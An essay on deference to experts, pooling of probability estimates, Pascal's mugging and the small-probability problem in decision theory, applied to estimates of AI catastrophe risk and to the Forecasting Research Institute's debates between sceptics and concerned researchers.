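*In defence of epistemic modesty* (Lewis, 2017) gives an extreme answer to the question of how far an ordinary person should move towards other people's views. Lewis argues that, in most cases, a person should pay "scarcely any attention" to the view she finds most persuasive and should instead adopt an idealised consensus of experts. This extends Christensen's point about the restaurant bill. If a thousand equally good judges had considered a question, your answer would be one of a thousand, and it wouldn't be more likely to be right because it was yours.

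Eliezer Yudkowsky attacked this whole way of thinking in his book *Inadequate Equilibria*, which came out the same autumn, though he was not answering Lewis in particular. When Lewis posted his essay on the forum LessWrong under the name Thrasymachus, one commenter worried that readers would think Yudkowsky meant only this strong version by "modesty".

Yudkowsky's main argument is that experts deserve trust only where they are rewarded for being right. He wouldn't try to outguess the price of a heavily traded share, because anyone who spots a mistake in it can make money by correcting it. But he felt entitled to say that the Bank of Japan was creating too little money, because its officials would not personally gain from getting it right and several economists he trusted agreed with him. He answers the worry that a crank would feel just as sure by arguing that people who are awake can know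 they are awake, even though dreamers can't tell that they are dreaming. He also suspects that modesty is popular partly because of anxiety about status, though he says people should judge the idea on its merits before they psychoanalyse its supporters.

His test works well for deciding when experts may be wrong, but much less well for showing that the person applying it is right. She may have poor incentives too, and she may remember her successful disagreements with experts but forget the unsuccessful ones. On AI catastrophe, no group passes the test, because nobody can collect on a bet that humanity will die out, and people can build careers on either alarm or reassurance.

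Another problem arises when people apply modesty to itself. A commenter on *In defence of epistemic modesty distillation*, a summary of Lewis's essay, asks what a modest person should do if the experts on knowledge reject strong modesty, as many do. Adam Elga avoids the problem by exempting the principle from its own advice. Christensen thinks a person should keep following a true principle even when she has reason to doubt it, which means tolerating some of the mismatch that Horowitz criticises. A reader could also take the objection as a reason to defer a good deal, but not completely.

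### Averaging 50% and 5%

Suppose a reader puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 50% and the people she respects put it at 5%. A common way to combine such estimates is to average the logarithms of their odds, which is equivalent to multiplying the two odds and taking the square root. Her odds are 1 to 1 and theirs are 1 to 19, so the combined odds are about 0.23, or a probability of 19%. Other assumptions lead to very different results.

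| How she combines 50% and 5% | Result |
|---|---|
| Ordinary average of the two | 27.5% |
| Log odds, half the weight on herself and half on the others | 19% |
| Log odds, equal weight for herself and each of ten others | 6% |
| Separate evidence, everyone having started from 1%, one other person | 84% |

The last row uses the same reasoning as the Ann and Bob example. If the reader and the other person both started at 1%, and quite different evidence moved her to 50% and the other person to 5%, then both found reasons for more concern. Together, those reasons justify more concern than either person had alone. Averaging makes more sense when people have seen much the same evidence but judge it differently. AI is closer to this second case, because most of the arguments are public.

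As with Bates's survey, one extreme number can dominate an average of this kind. Yudkowsky has put the chance of catastrophe above 95%, and Yann LeCun, while he was Meta's chief AI scientist, put it below 0.01%. If we treat those figures as exact, the pooled estimate is 4%. If LeCun had said 1%, it would be 30%. It is hard to think of evidence that could distinguish a 1% risk of this kind from a 0.01% one, yet the pooled estimate depends heavily on which he chose.

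### Hinton's two numbers

Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks and left Google in 2023 to speak about the dangers of AI, has pooled opinions this way in public. In a June 2024 question-and-answer session with METR, he said of the existential threat, "I actually think that the risk is more than 50%", but added that he doesn't say that "because there are other people who think it's less". He gave 10 to 20% as a plausible figure that "takes into account the opinions of everybody I know".

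He didn't describe a method. If he had started from exactly 50% and given everyone else's estimates half the weight, averaging in log odds, his 10 to 20% would imply that the others averaged between about 1% and 6%. He may well not have calculated it so exactly. TechSpot quotes him as calling his 10 to 20% chance of an AI takeover "just a wild guess".

Hinton's public estimates have also varied. According to *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, he told the BBC's *Newsnight* in September 2026 that 10% seemed a reasonable estimate of the chance that AI kills everyone, that it would be silly to say 1%, and that nobody knows how to calculate the chance. Six weeks later, the headline of Alpañés's (2026) interview in *El País*, *Geoffrey Hinton, the godfather of AI*, quoted him as putting the chance that AI will destroy us at 1%. The wording may explain part of the difference, since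 "take over", "destroy us" and "existential threat" are different events and he doesn't always give a date. But 1% and 10% are too far apart to treat his stated number as a precise result.

The 2024 remark is more useful than any of the later figures because it gives both a personal credence and one adjusted for the views of peers. Lewis recommends keeping the two separate. *In defence of epistemic modesty* gives the example of a person who says that "by my lights" the credence is 0.8, but that it is 0.6 once she accounts for her peers. He thinks the personal figure is usually the better one to publish, because other people can then combine it with other views themselves.

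### Counting the same opinion twice

Suppose one expert's personal estimate is 50% and another's is 5%. The first expert defers by averaging the two in log odds, and publishes 19%. The second publishes 5%. A reader who averages the published figures the same way gets 10%, but she would have got 19% from the personal estimates. She has unknowingly given the second expert's estimate three quarters of the weight. Someone who averages Hinton's 10 to 20% with his colleagues' figures makes the same mistake, because Hinton's figure already takes their views into account.

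If the second expert defers as well, both publish 19%. The reader then gets the right average, but the experts appear to agree when one of them privately thinks the risk is ten times as large as the other does. She will probably be much too confident in the 19%.

Experts may also adjust the numbers they give in public for reasons unrelated to evidence. According to 凤凰网, a safety researcher who resigned from Anthropic wrote that many executives and senior researchers word their statements to the press carefully to sound reasonable, and that he had heard the same people express fear in private. This is one man's account, and he was leaving in protest. If he is right, someone who defers to the published numbers is partly deferring to what experts think sounds respectable.

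A whole field can lose information this way. A commenter on *In defence of epistemic modesty* describes a simulated crowd whose members guess the weight of a cow in turn. Each person announces a mixture of her own estimate and the average of the guesses so far. The more they defer, the more slowly their average approaches the true weight.

Deference can make a crowd's average depend mostly on whoever spoke first. Suppose the first person announces what she sees, and everyone after her announces an estimate that gives 90% of the weight to the average of earlier announcements and 10% to her own observation. After a hundred people have spoken, the first person's observation still makes up about 66% of the average, compared with 1% if nobody had deferred. Each person who defers may well announce a better guess than she would have made alone, but the crowd loses most of the information its members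 had. If everyone announced her own observation and averaged privately, each would have a good estimate and the crowd would lose no information.

### Choosing whom to defer to

A person can't apply modesty until she has decided who her peers and superiors are. On AI risk, the three obvious candidates each have a serious defect.

People who specialise in AI risk know the arguments best, but most of them chose the field because they were already worried. If a hundred people enter with an average risk estimate of 30% and still average 30% five years later, that figure mostly reflects who entered. A change of mind is more informative. Someone who moves from 2% to 20% after studying the question has multiplied her odds by about 12. But converts may be better known than people who studied the question and lost interest, so it is better to look at people whom someone else selected to study the argument.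 Good Judgment recruited the superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's report, and their median estimate of the total risk rose between the first round and the last. This is some evidence that study raises people's estimates, although ChatGPT and GPT-4 also came out between those rounds.

Critics from outside the field have not gone through this selection, but many of them have not studied the argument either. Huang knows a great deal about chips, and he also sells them to the companies whose products Hinton warns about. He complained that all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong. Hinton did say in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists, and hospitals still need radiologists. That counts against his sense of timing, but it has little bearing on whether people could control a system cleverer than they are. Hinton replied that he had not been predicting anything specific, only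 pointing to a serious risk. A critic who can state the argument in a form its defenders accept and then name the premise he rejects, as Thorstad can, deserves more weight than one who reports only his prior by calling the idea absurd.

Superforecasters, unlike the other two groups, have a long record of scored predictions. But those scores come from questions that could be settled within months or a few years. Much of the skill also lies in finding similar past cases, and here people disagree about which cases are similar. Specialists and superforecasters spent months exchanging arguments in a 2022 tournament and ended nearly as far apart as they had begun, so the reader can't expect the groups to settle the matter for her.

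Choosing experts separately for each premise helps. In Carlsmith's version, engineers are good judges of whether anyone can build the systems, and people who run companies know something about the incentives. Researchers who train and test models have the most relevant experience of how hard they are to make safe. Superforecasters may be best at predicting how governments and militaries would respond once things started to go wrong. Each group still has to assume that the earlier premises are true.

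The reader has to use her own judgment to decide who is reliable. This makes it possible to cheat, because she can keep her opinion by rating the people who share it as more reliable. Ideally, she would choose her experts before she knows what they conclude, but she can still consider their reasons. If the friend at the restaurant had said that her share was $450, more than the whole bill, nobody would average the two answers.

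If she still can't rank the groups, she can check how much the ranking matters. Suppose the specialists she trusts say 20% and the generalists say 1%. Averaging their log odds with equal weights gives about 5%. Putting three quarters of the weight on the specialists gives about 10%, and putting three quarters on the generalists gives about 2%. No weighting of these groups would get her to one in a million.

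## Acting on a conclusion one thinks improbable

The homeowner who heard her neighbour's argument about the river ended with a credence of 3.6% that her house would flood this winter. She doesn't believe it will flood, but she might still buy a barrier for the door. Suppose a flood would do $100,000 of damage and an $800 barrier would halve the chance of one. The barrier saves her $1,800 on average (half of 3.6% of $100,000), so it is worth buying even though she will probably never need it. It would still be worth buying at a credence of 2%, where it saves $1,000 on average, but below 1.6% it costs more than it saves.

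Someone who is 98% confident that AI will not cause a catastrophe can support expensive precautions without contradicting herself if she is comparing expected values. The expected value of an option is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. If people should choose by expected value, a precaution against a very improbable loss can be worth taking, provided the loss it might prevent is large enough.

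The same rule gives strange advice when the probability is tiny and the stakes are enormous. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that a 10<sup>-20</sup> chance of 10<sup>40</sup> units of something good has the same expected value as a certainty of 10<sup>20</sup> units. Few people would find the two equally attractive.

### The mugger's offer

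In *Pascal's Mugging*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use magic powers from outside our universe to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people. The arrows are mathematical shorthand for very large numbers. 3^^3 is 3 to the power of 27, or about 7.6 trillion. 3^^^3 is a tower of about 7.6 trillion threes, each the exponent of the one below, and 3^^^^3 is far larger still.

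The threat is almost certainly a lie. But a common way of making Occam's razor precise gives a hypothesis a lower probability the more information it takes to describe, and 3^^^^3 takes very little. Adding another arrow makes the threat hugely worse but hardly more complicated. Even if the probability had as many zeros after the decimal point as the Bible has letters, multiplying it by 3^^^^3 would still give practically 3^^^^3. Yudkowsky had no intention of paying, but he couldn't say what was wrong with the calculation. He worried that an AI designed to follow it would have no instinct to dismiss the threat.

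Some readers answered that the stranger might be just as likely to kill all those people because he got the money as because he didn't, so the two possibilities cancel out. Another replied that people do what they say somewhat more often than chance. With stakes this high, even the slightest imbalance is enough to favor paying.

Bostrom (2009) retold the story with more manageable numbers in *Pascal's mugging*. The mugger has forgotten his gun, so he offers a deal to Blaise Pascal, the philosopher who argued that a chance of infinite happiness in heaven makes it rational to believe in God. Pascal has 10 livres in his wallet, worth one happy day to him. He thinks there is a one in 10 quadrillion chance that the mugger has magic powers and would keep any promise, however generous. The mugger then promises him 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days. Pascal's expected gain is 100 happy days in exchange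 for one, so he hands over his wallet. He can't reject the deal by objecting to infinite values, because everything in the offer is finite.

### Trusting big promises less

Earlier in the dialogue, Pascal had a better answer. He thought there might be a one in 1,000 chance that the mugger would return with 100 livres, but a much lower chance that he would return with 20,000. If Pascal's credence always fell at least as fast as the promise grew, the mugger would gain nothing by promising more. Pascal loses the argument when he agrees to assign the same probability to every promise.

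A reason for credences to behave this way is that at most about one person in a trillion can control the fate of a trillion others, so anybody should start out doubting that she does. An archived Wikipedia article, *Pascal's mugging*, traces this type of reply to a comment by the economist Robin Hanson under Yudkowsky's post.

The drawback of such a low prior is that no evidence can overcome it. Someone whose prior is one in 3^^^^3 would stay unmoved even if the mugger rearranged the stars to spell her name, because no observation a human could make has a likelihood ratio anywhere near large enough. MacAskill's prior against living at the most influential time has a milder form of this problem. Yudkowsky considered a different penalty, on hypotheses that would take a lot of computation to simulate. That would also block the mugger's argument, but it would favour the view that the galaxies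 are lights on a painted backdrop, because a backdrop takes much less computation to simulate than real galaxies.

### Putting a ceiling on value

Bostrom's Pascal thinks twice as many happy days are always twice as good. If he instead thought that no number of extra days could be worth more than a million ordinary ones, the best possible offer would have an expected value of one ten-billionth of a day, and he would keep his wallet. Economists call a utility function with such a limit bounded.

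A ceiling on value is easier to accept for one's own happiness than for other people's lives, since the millionth person to die in a disaster loses as much as the first. Beckstead and Thomas (2023) add in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that how close the world is to the ceiling would depend on things nobody can affect. If enough people lived wonderful lives in distant galaxies long ago, rescuing hundreds of millions of people from extreme poverty today would have only trivial value.

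A ceiling on value can also favor long shots. Beckstead and Thomas describe a utopia whose historians think it very unlikely, but can't rule out, that earlier generations lived in misery and falsified the records. If the records are accurate, the world is already close to the ceiling, and a modest benefit to everyone alive adds almost nothing. If they are false, the world is further below the ceiling, and a benefit can add more. Helping a handful of people if the records are false may therefore be better than helping everyone if they are accurate.

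### Ignoring tiny probabilities

The philosopher Bradley Monton, in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), proposes treating very small probabilities as zero whatever the stakes, an idea that goes back at least to a 1714 letter by the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli. Monton argues that expected value is a good guide for someone who faces the same gamble again and again, because her gains and losses average out. But we live only once, and nobody lives long enough for a gamble at one in 10 quadrillion to average out. Wilkinson's *In defense of fanaticism* (2020) grants that this has some force for a person's choices about her own life. But how well the whole world goes depends on countless decisions by different people, and over that many decisions even long shots can pay off.

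Another philosopher, Nicholas Smith, argues that real people can't calculate with unlimited precision, so any rule for them must tolerate small errors. Everyone may ignore outcomes with a probability of zero, and therefore also outcomes within some small margin of zero. Wilkinson objects that the new rule needs a margin too. If people may ignore anything below one in a million, the same tolerance lets them ignore anything below two in a million, then three in a million, and eventually everything. (Smith himself prefers a threshold that varies with the choice, which wouldn't always stop a mugger.)

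Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* argues instead from the limits of people's evidence, which is often too coarse to fix a very small probability. That can be a good reason to round the probability down to zero. Pascal, for example, couldn't tell from anything he saw in the alley whether the chance was one in 10 quadrillion or a thousand times smaller. This argument wouldn't justify ignoring small probabilities that people know well, such as the odds in a lottery.

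Every version of this policy needs a definition of a single outcome. Suppose the policy is to ignore outcomes with a probability below one in a million, and a machine is about to kill one person picked at random from ten million. Each possible death has a probability of one in ten million, so someone who ignores each of them ignores a death that is certain to happen. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* suggests grouping similar outcomes before applying the threshold. This resolves the machine case, but the verdict can then depend on how someone groups the outcomes.

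Beckstead and Thomas revise the policy to ignore only the extreme ends of the range of outcomes, except to break ties. This avoids the grouping problem but still treats probabilities just above and just below the threshold very differently. Creating 10<sup>80</sup> good lives with a probability just below the threshold would be no better than creating a single life with a probability just above it.

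### Shrinking rough estimates

In GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), Karnofsky answers that the mugger's estimate is too rough to take at face value. He starts with a beer-ranking website that adds ten imaginary reviews at the site's average score, 3.66 out of 5, to each beer's real ones. A beer with three five-star reviews gets about 3.97, and one with a hundred gets about 4.88. The less evidence there is for an unusual score, the closer the site keeps the beer's score to the average.

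Karnofsky models the value of an action with two bell curves. The first is the prior, which describes how much good such actions usually do, and the second describes the error in the new estimate. Bayes' rule then gives an average of the two central values, each weighted by 1 divided by the square of its curve's spread (the standard deviation).

Say the prior has a mean of 0 and a spread of 1. Somebody estimates that an action is worth 1,000, but so roughly that the error also has a spread of 1,000. The prior gets a weight of 1 and the estimate a weight of one in a million. The result is

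(0 × 1 + 1,000 × 0.000001) ÷ (1 + 0.000001) ≈ 0.001.

In general, an estimate of X with an error of X shrinks to X ÷ (X² + 1).

| Estimate, with an error of the same size | Value after shrinking |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.099 |
| 100 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 |

Once the size of a claim exceeds 1, a larger claim is worth less. Karnofsky likes this result because he thinks a threat to harm one person should worry us more than a threat to harm 3^^^3 people. He also says he trusts the intuitions behind the formula more than the formula itself.

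Karnofsky's result depends mostly on the bell curve. A value of 1,000 is a thousand standard deviations above the mean, so under this prior such actions are practically impossible before anybody has made an estimate. Suppose instead that one action in a thousand is worth 1,000 and the others are worth nothing. The average action is then worth 1, and the same rough estimate raises that to about 1.6, some 1,600 times what Karnofsky's formula gives. The bell curve seems reasonable for the mugger, but it is harder to defend for medicine or war, where a few decisions have mattered vastly more than the rest.

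### Reckless, timid or intransitive

Each of these replies has a drawback, and Beckstead and Thomas proved that some drawback is unavoidable. In their story, a dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then keeps offering swaps that each multiply the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 swaps, the person has a ticket for 10<sup>50,000</sup> years with less than one chance in 10<sup>21</sup> of working, and dies that night.

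Every swap looked like an improvement, yet the last ticket seems much worse than the first. A theory of what to choose can resolve this conflict in three ways.

A theory for choosing between the tickets must be reckless, timid or intransitive, because if every swap is an improvement and a series of improvements always leads to something better, the last ticket is better than the first. On a reckless theory, the last ticket should be accepted, and any certain good, however large, is worth giving up for an arbitrarily small chance of something big enough. On a timid theory, one of the swaps should be refused, because at that point no increase in the prize, however large, makes up for a tiny fall in the probability. On an intransitive theory, B can be better than A, and C better than B, without C being better than A.

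Timidity has a drawback even when the probabilities are ordinary. Suppose a machine has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. An engineer can make it save 10,000 instead, except that in 1% of the cases where it would have saved 1,000, it will save only 999. That is plainly an improvement. She can then raise the 10,000 to 100,000 by lowering the 999 to 998. After a thousand such changes, the machine has a 9.9% chance of saving 10<sup>1,003</sup> lives and otherwise saves nobody. A timid theory can imply that this is no better than the original machine, in which case it must also imply that at least one of the changes was not an improvement.

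Reckless theories run into trouble with the St Petersburg game, which pays 2 units of value with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. Each possible prize adds 1 to the expected value, so the total is infinite. A ticket holder who follows a reckless theory would therefore swap any prize she won for a fresh ticket, even though that prize is one the fresh ticket could pay. Reckless theories also rank any chance of an infinite reward above every finite reward. Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* argues that their followers would have to spend their time looking for tiny differences in the chance of infinite value. He thinks it would be suspiciously convenient if those differences always cancelled out.

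Beckstead and Thomas are not inclined to accept intransitivity and say little about it. Someone who prefers each ticket to the one before, but the first to the last, might pay for every swap and then pay again to get the first ticket back.

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel responded in *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024) that decision theory is still useful elsewhere even if it fails when the values are huge, and that people can sometimes set it aside without being irrational. This is probably an accurate description of sensible people. But someone still has to decide in which cases the theory fails, and people who disagree about AI are likely to disagree about that too.

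### The case for following tiny probabilities

Wilkinson accepts recklessness, which he calls fanaticism. In his main example, a donor has $2,000. She can save one life for certain by paying for bednets against malaria, or she can fund speculative physics with a minute chance of making infinitely many blissful lives possible in the far future. Wilkinson concludes that funding the physics is better, however small the chance. He finds this counterintuitive, but he puts little weight on intuitions about small probabilities. He cites an experiment in which people wouldn't pay anything to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss.

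His most surprising argument concerns the Indus Valley civilisation, a Bronze Age society that historians know little about. He assumes that the best outcome is the one with the most total value, counting everything that ever happens, including the past. He also assumes that one option is better than another if, for every possible level of value, it gives a better chance of reaching that level.

Now suppose a donor doesn't think a one in a billion chance of saving a vast number of lives is better than saving one life for certain. She is also extremely unsure how good or bad life in the Indus Valley was, and her estimate has a spread of a billion lives' worth of value and thick tails. (Wilkinson uses a Cauchy distribution, whose extremes are much likelier than a bell curve's.) Saving the one life adds about a third of a billionth to the chance that the world's total value passes the middle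 level. The gamble adds half a billionth, because half the time the total would have fallen short, and the gamble has a one in a billion chance of lifting it over. If the prize is large enough, the gamble also adds more at every other level, so the donor has to prefer it.

But she also knows that if she spent years learning exactly what happened in the Indus Valley, she would not prefer it, whatever she found. To avoid this, she has to follow the tiny probability from the start or give up one of the assumptions. Wilkinson thinks fanaticism is the least absurd option. A donor could reasonably think it stranger to let people die of malaria for a chance of one in 10<sup>100</sup>, and reject the assumption that uncertainty about the distant past should affect her calculation.

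In *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, Wilkinson defends a related argument about ancient Egypt against objections by Jeffrey Sanford Russell and Zachary Goodsell. *Summary: Against Anti-Fanaticism* describes Christian Tarsney's middle position. He thinks a rule against ever acting on tiny probabilities conflicts with very plausible principles, but that people aren't obliged to act on such probabilities either.

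### Whether AI risk is a mugging

Critics often compare concern about AI catastrophe to Pascal's mugging. But Pascal's mugging involves a minute probability as well as enormous stakes, and the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Pascal's mugging* criticizes the use of the name for anything with high stakes. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* points out that people routinely insure against or act to prevent one-in-a-million risks. Carlsmith's original estimate of 5% is 50,000 times as high as that, and the superforecasters' estimate of 1% is 10,000 times as high.

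The comparison works better for what one person can do about the risk. Suppose the risk is 5%, and 10,000 people spending $10 billion between them could reduce it by a tenth, to 4.5%. (These numbers are invented, and the size of the reduction is the hardest to know.) On average, each person lowers the risk by one in two million. If a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people now alive, each person saves 4,000 lives in expectation, and the programme costs $250 per expected life saved. Wilkinson cites an estimate by GiveWell that bednets cost about $3,710 for each young child's life saved. So at 5%, the case for the programme doesn't depend on astronomical numbers of future people.

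At Thorstad's probability of 0.00002%, the same programme would lower the risk by one in 50 million and save 160 present lives in expectation, at about $62 million each. It would look worthwhile only if one also counted future generations. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, the mugger does this, using the scientific literature. If the Earth stays habitable for about a billion years with a billion people alive at a time, around ten quadrillion people could come to exist, and the programme would save 200 million lives in expectation. A reader who shares Thorstad's credence and refuses to pay the mugger can consistently reject the programme too.

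If all 10,000 people dismissed one in two million as negligible, even while taking 5% seriously, nobody would do the work and the risk would stay at 5%. Similarly, a million votes often decide an election, even though one vote almost never does. The mugger's case is different because the probability stays tiny however many people pay him. Kosonen (2023) argues in *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future* that ignoring small probabilities doesn't undermine longtermism, the view that what matters most morally is the far future.

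Karnofsky's shrinkage applies more to the invented tenth than to the 5%, because nobody has measured how much safety work reduces the risk. Some of that work could even increase it, for instance by making dangerous systems more useful. Karnofsky was writing partly against people who said that charities working to prevent extinction must be the best to support, because "any imaginable probability of success" would be enough. A donor who can't say how her money would help can rely only on that argument.

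### Whether the numbers are good enough for policy

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should not use these probabilities. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they look for a method that could justify such a number to a sceptic. Insurers can estimate a driver's risk by counting accidents among similar drivers, but no past event is similar enough to extinction by AI. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have seen thousands of small impacts and understand the physics, but there is no comparable theory of how technology and governments will develop. That leaves personal judgment, which they call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

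They argue that a good forecasting record wouldn't show that the numbers are reliable. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. Telling them apart would take about a hundred million scored forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another. So a forecaster could have an excellent record and still overestimate rare disasters by a factor of 10,000. They suspect many forecasters do, because people who fear AI are more likely to take up forecasting.

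In their view, a liberal state shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This concern is more pressing when policy is based on expected value, because with billions of lives at stake, even a 1% risk seems to justify drastic measures such as stopping AI development. They would prefer governments to adopt policies that make sense across a range of estimates of the risk and help even if it is negligible.

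A reader replied under the essay that the same uncertainty applies to Narayanan and Kapoor's own position. They say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk, which is also a forecast without a reference class. The reader added that policies should also help on balance if the risk turns out to be high.

A government that does nothing is also making an assumption about the probability. Suppose it would spend up to $5 million to prevent one death, and believes that the $10 billion programme would reduce the risk by a tenth. If it refuses to fund the programme because of the cost, it is acting as if the risk were below 0.00025%, or one in 400,000. That figure needs as much defence as anyone's estimate of 5%, even if the government has never written it down. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the burden of proof falls on those who want to limit other people's freedom. That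 is a good reason to demand more evidence for a ban than for a research budget, but it doesn't make the risk smaller.

Another reader pointed out that a policymaker needs to know how much a policy would change the risk, which one can't learn from an overall probability of catastrophe. One can estimate the danger from asteroids if nobody does anything, but there is no such baseline for AI, because companies already try to make their systems controllable in order to sell them.

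### Precautions that suit many credences

The homeowner needed to know only that her risk was above 1.6%, not whether it was 2% or 3.6%. The table gives the same kind of break-even point for some hypothetical AI policies, again assuming 8 billion lives valued at $5 million each.

| Policy | Cost | Share of the risk it removes | Worth the cost if the risk is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and testing | $10 billion | 10% | 0.00025% |
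| Research and testing that achieve little | $10 billion | 0.1% | 0.025% |
| A long pause in AI development | $20 trillion | 20% | 0.25% |
| A long pause that might backfire | $20 trillion | 2% on balance | 2.5% |

Research and testing are justified for nearly everyone, including people who put the risk of catastrophe at 0.1% and expect such work to achieve little. Thorstad, who puts the risk at 0.00002%, is an exception. At 1%, the long pause is justified if it works as intended, but not if it has a fair chance of backfiring. If restrictions would increase the risk on balance, as Narayanan and Kapoor believe, then no credence in catastrophe justifies them, and a higher credence strengthens the case against them. So two people who both put the risk at 5% can reach opposite conclusions about a pause.

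Precautions are easiest to justify when they are cheap, easy to reverse and useful for other reasons. Protecting AI models from theft also protects the companies that own them. Testing systems before release catches ordinary faults, and a reliable way to shut a system down is useful whenever it misbehaves. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves recommend forecasting milestones that people can check, such as AI's effects on jobs, and making policy quicker to respond to new evidence. Someone who gives the conclusion a 0.1% chance of being true and someone who gives it 20% can both support all of these measures, and the resulting evidence may lead one of them to change their estimate.

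## What happened when forecasters argued about AI risk

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions and how to improve them, has twice had people who disagreed about the risk of an AI catastrophe spend months exchanging arguments. Both times their estimates hardly moved, though reasonable people who start at, say, 0.1% and 25% should presumably end up closer together after that much discussion.

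### The 2022 tournament

The institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats. They forecast events ranging from a few years away to as far off as 2100.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone. Superforecasters and experts then discussed the questions in separate groups. Next, the organisers merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and the merged teams debated the questions again and submitted new forecasts. In the last stage, each team could read what another team had written and revise its forecasts once more.

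Nobody could score the long-range questions in time to reward accuracy, so the institute tried bonuses for people who both wrote persuasive explanations and accurately predicted other participants' forecasts. In the recruitment notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, the organisers said they wanted explanations that would change people's views "in the right direction".

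Few people changed their minds, even among the most active, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The two types of forecaster were closest on nuclear war and furthest apart on AI. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, give the median answers on AI:

| By 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
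| AI causes a catastrophe (at least a tenth of humanity dies within five years) | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI causes human extinction | 0.38% | 3% |

Estimates this small depend partly on how the question is asked. In a separate survey of the public, people who answered in odds ("1 in X") put the risk of extinction about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. An employee of the institute thought the wording would matter less to superforecasters, who are used to probabilities, and to experts, who mostly had views already. That is plausible, but nobody had tested it. Wording is less likely to explain the eightfold gap between the groups, since both answered the same question.

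Participants gave a simpler explanation for the deadlock: many of them had barely argued. One recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single forecast about pandemics, then waiting more than a week for comments, by which time they had forgotten the details. The dozen members of this person's team mostly used anonymous usernames. Another participant had often changed their mind in conversation but couldn't remember ever doing so in a comment thread. About 19% of the superforecasters and 51% of the experts dropped out.

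Some doubted that the right people had taken part. Peter McCluskey, a participant who was worried about AI, did not notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning. He also admitted that he had been unprepared to explain why AI was underhyped, because he had half forgotten that smart people disagreed. A participant on the other side complained that most of the worried camp understood machine learning only superficially. Scott Alexander suggested in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* that many participants had never really encountered the arguments for AI extinction before, and that two months of discussing them alongside a dozen other questions was too little time to absorb them.

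### Eleven sceptics and eleven worriers

The institute's second attempt, in April and May 2023, was meant to remove these excuses. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why, and agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and explained their reasons well. The concerned group were 11 AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject. The institute expected them to put the risk above 10%, and found many of them through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

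The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky on why this century may be the most important in history, and most of them attended question-and-answer sessions with AI risk experts from DeepMind and elsewhere. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, and each had to summarise the other's view.

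They forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. For this project, that meant extinction or a collapse that, for a million years, kept either the human population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year. This definition is narrow enough to exclude an AI takeover that left most people alive and prosperous.

| | Sceptics, start | Sceptics, end | Concerned, start | Concerned, end |
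|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.10% | 0.12% | 25% | 20% |
| Mean | 0.54% | 0.46% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Lowest | 0.0000001% | 0.0001% | 4% | 2.4% |
| Highest | 3% | 2% | 65% | 55% |

The gap between the two groups' medians narrowed by about a fifth in percentage points. The ratio of the concerned group's median odds to the sceptical group's fell from about 330 to about 210.

Most of even this small movement seems to have had other causes. GPT-4 had just come out, and politicians and the public were starting to pay attention. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three gave that reaction as the reason. One had moved some probability from catastrophe to an AI "takeover", which the definition didn't cover, and one gave no reason. Only the sixth cited something like an argument, a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans appeared. Among the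 sceptics, five raised their estimates and four lowered them. (Another sceptic's went up because the first one contained a typing error.)

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four hypotheses: that the groups had not understood each other, that they expected different things by 2030, that their longer-run expectations differed, and that they disagreed about matters much broader than AI.

Rosenberg and colleagues found moderate evidence against the idea that the groups disagreed because they misunderstood each other's arguments. At the end, participants listed the best arguments for each side, and the lists matched well. The sceptics thought extinction would need many things to go wrong. A concerned participant summarised this as "Extinction looks conjunctive", and gave "Non-extinction looks conjunctive" as an argument for the concerned side. Carlsmith and Soares have the same dispute about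 which outcome requires many things to happen, and both groups could describe it without settling it. People can list an argument without appreciating its strength, though, and Rosenberg and colleagues allow that a deeper understanding might take longer.

### What a crux is worth

To test the second hypothesis, participants looked for cruxes, in this case events that might happen by 2030 and would change their estimates of the risk. They and the organisers came up with about 250 ideas and made forecasts on the best few dozen.

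A good crux has to be informative and reasonably uncertain. An AI system that killed a million people next year would alarm almost everyone, but someone who thinks this almost impossible doesn't expect to learn much by waiting to see whether it happens. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore measured a crux by its value of information, meaning how much a person expects to learn from the answer.

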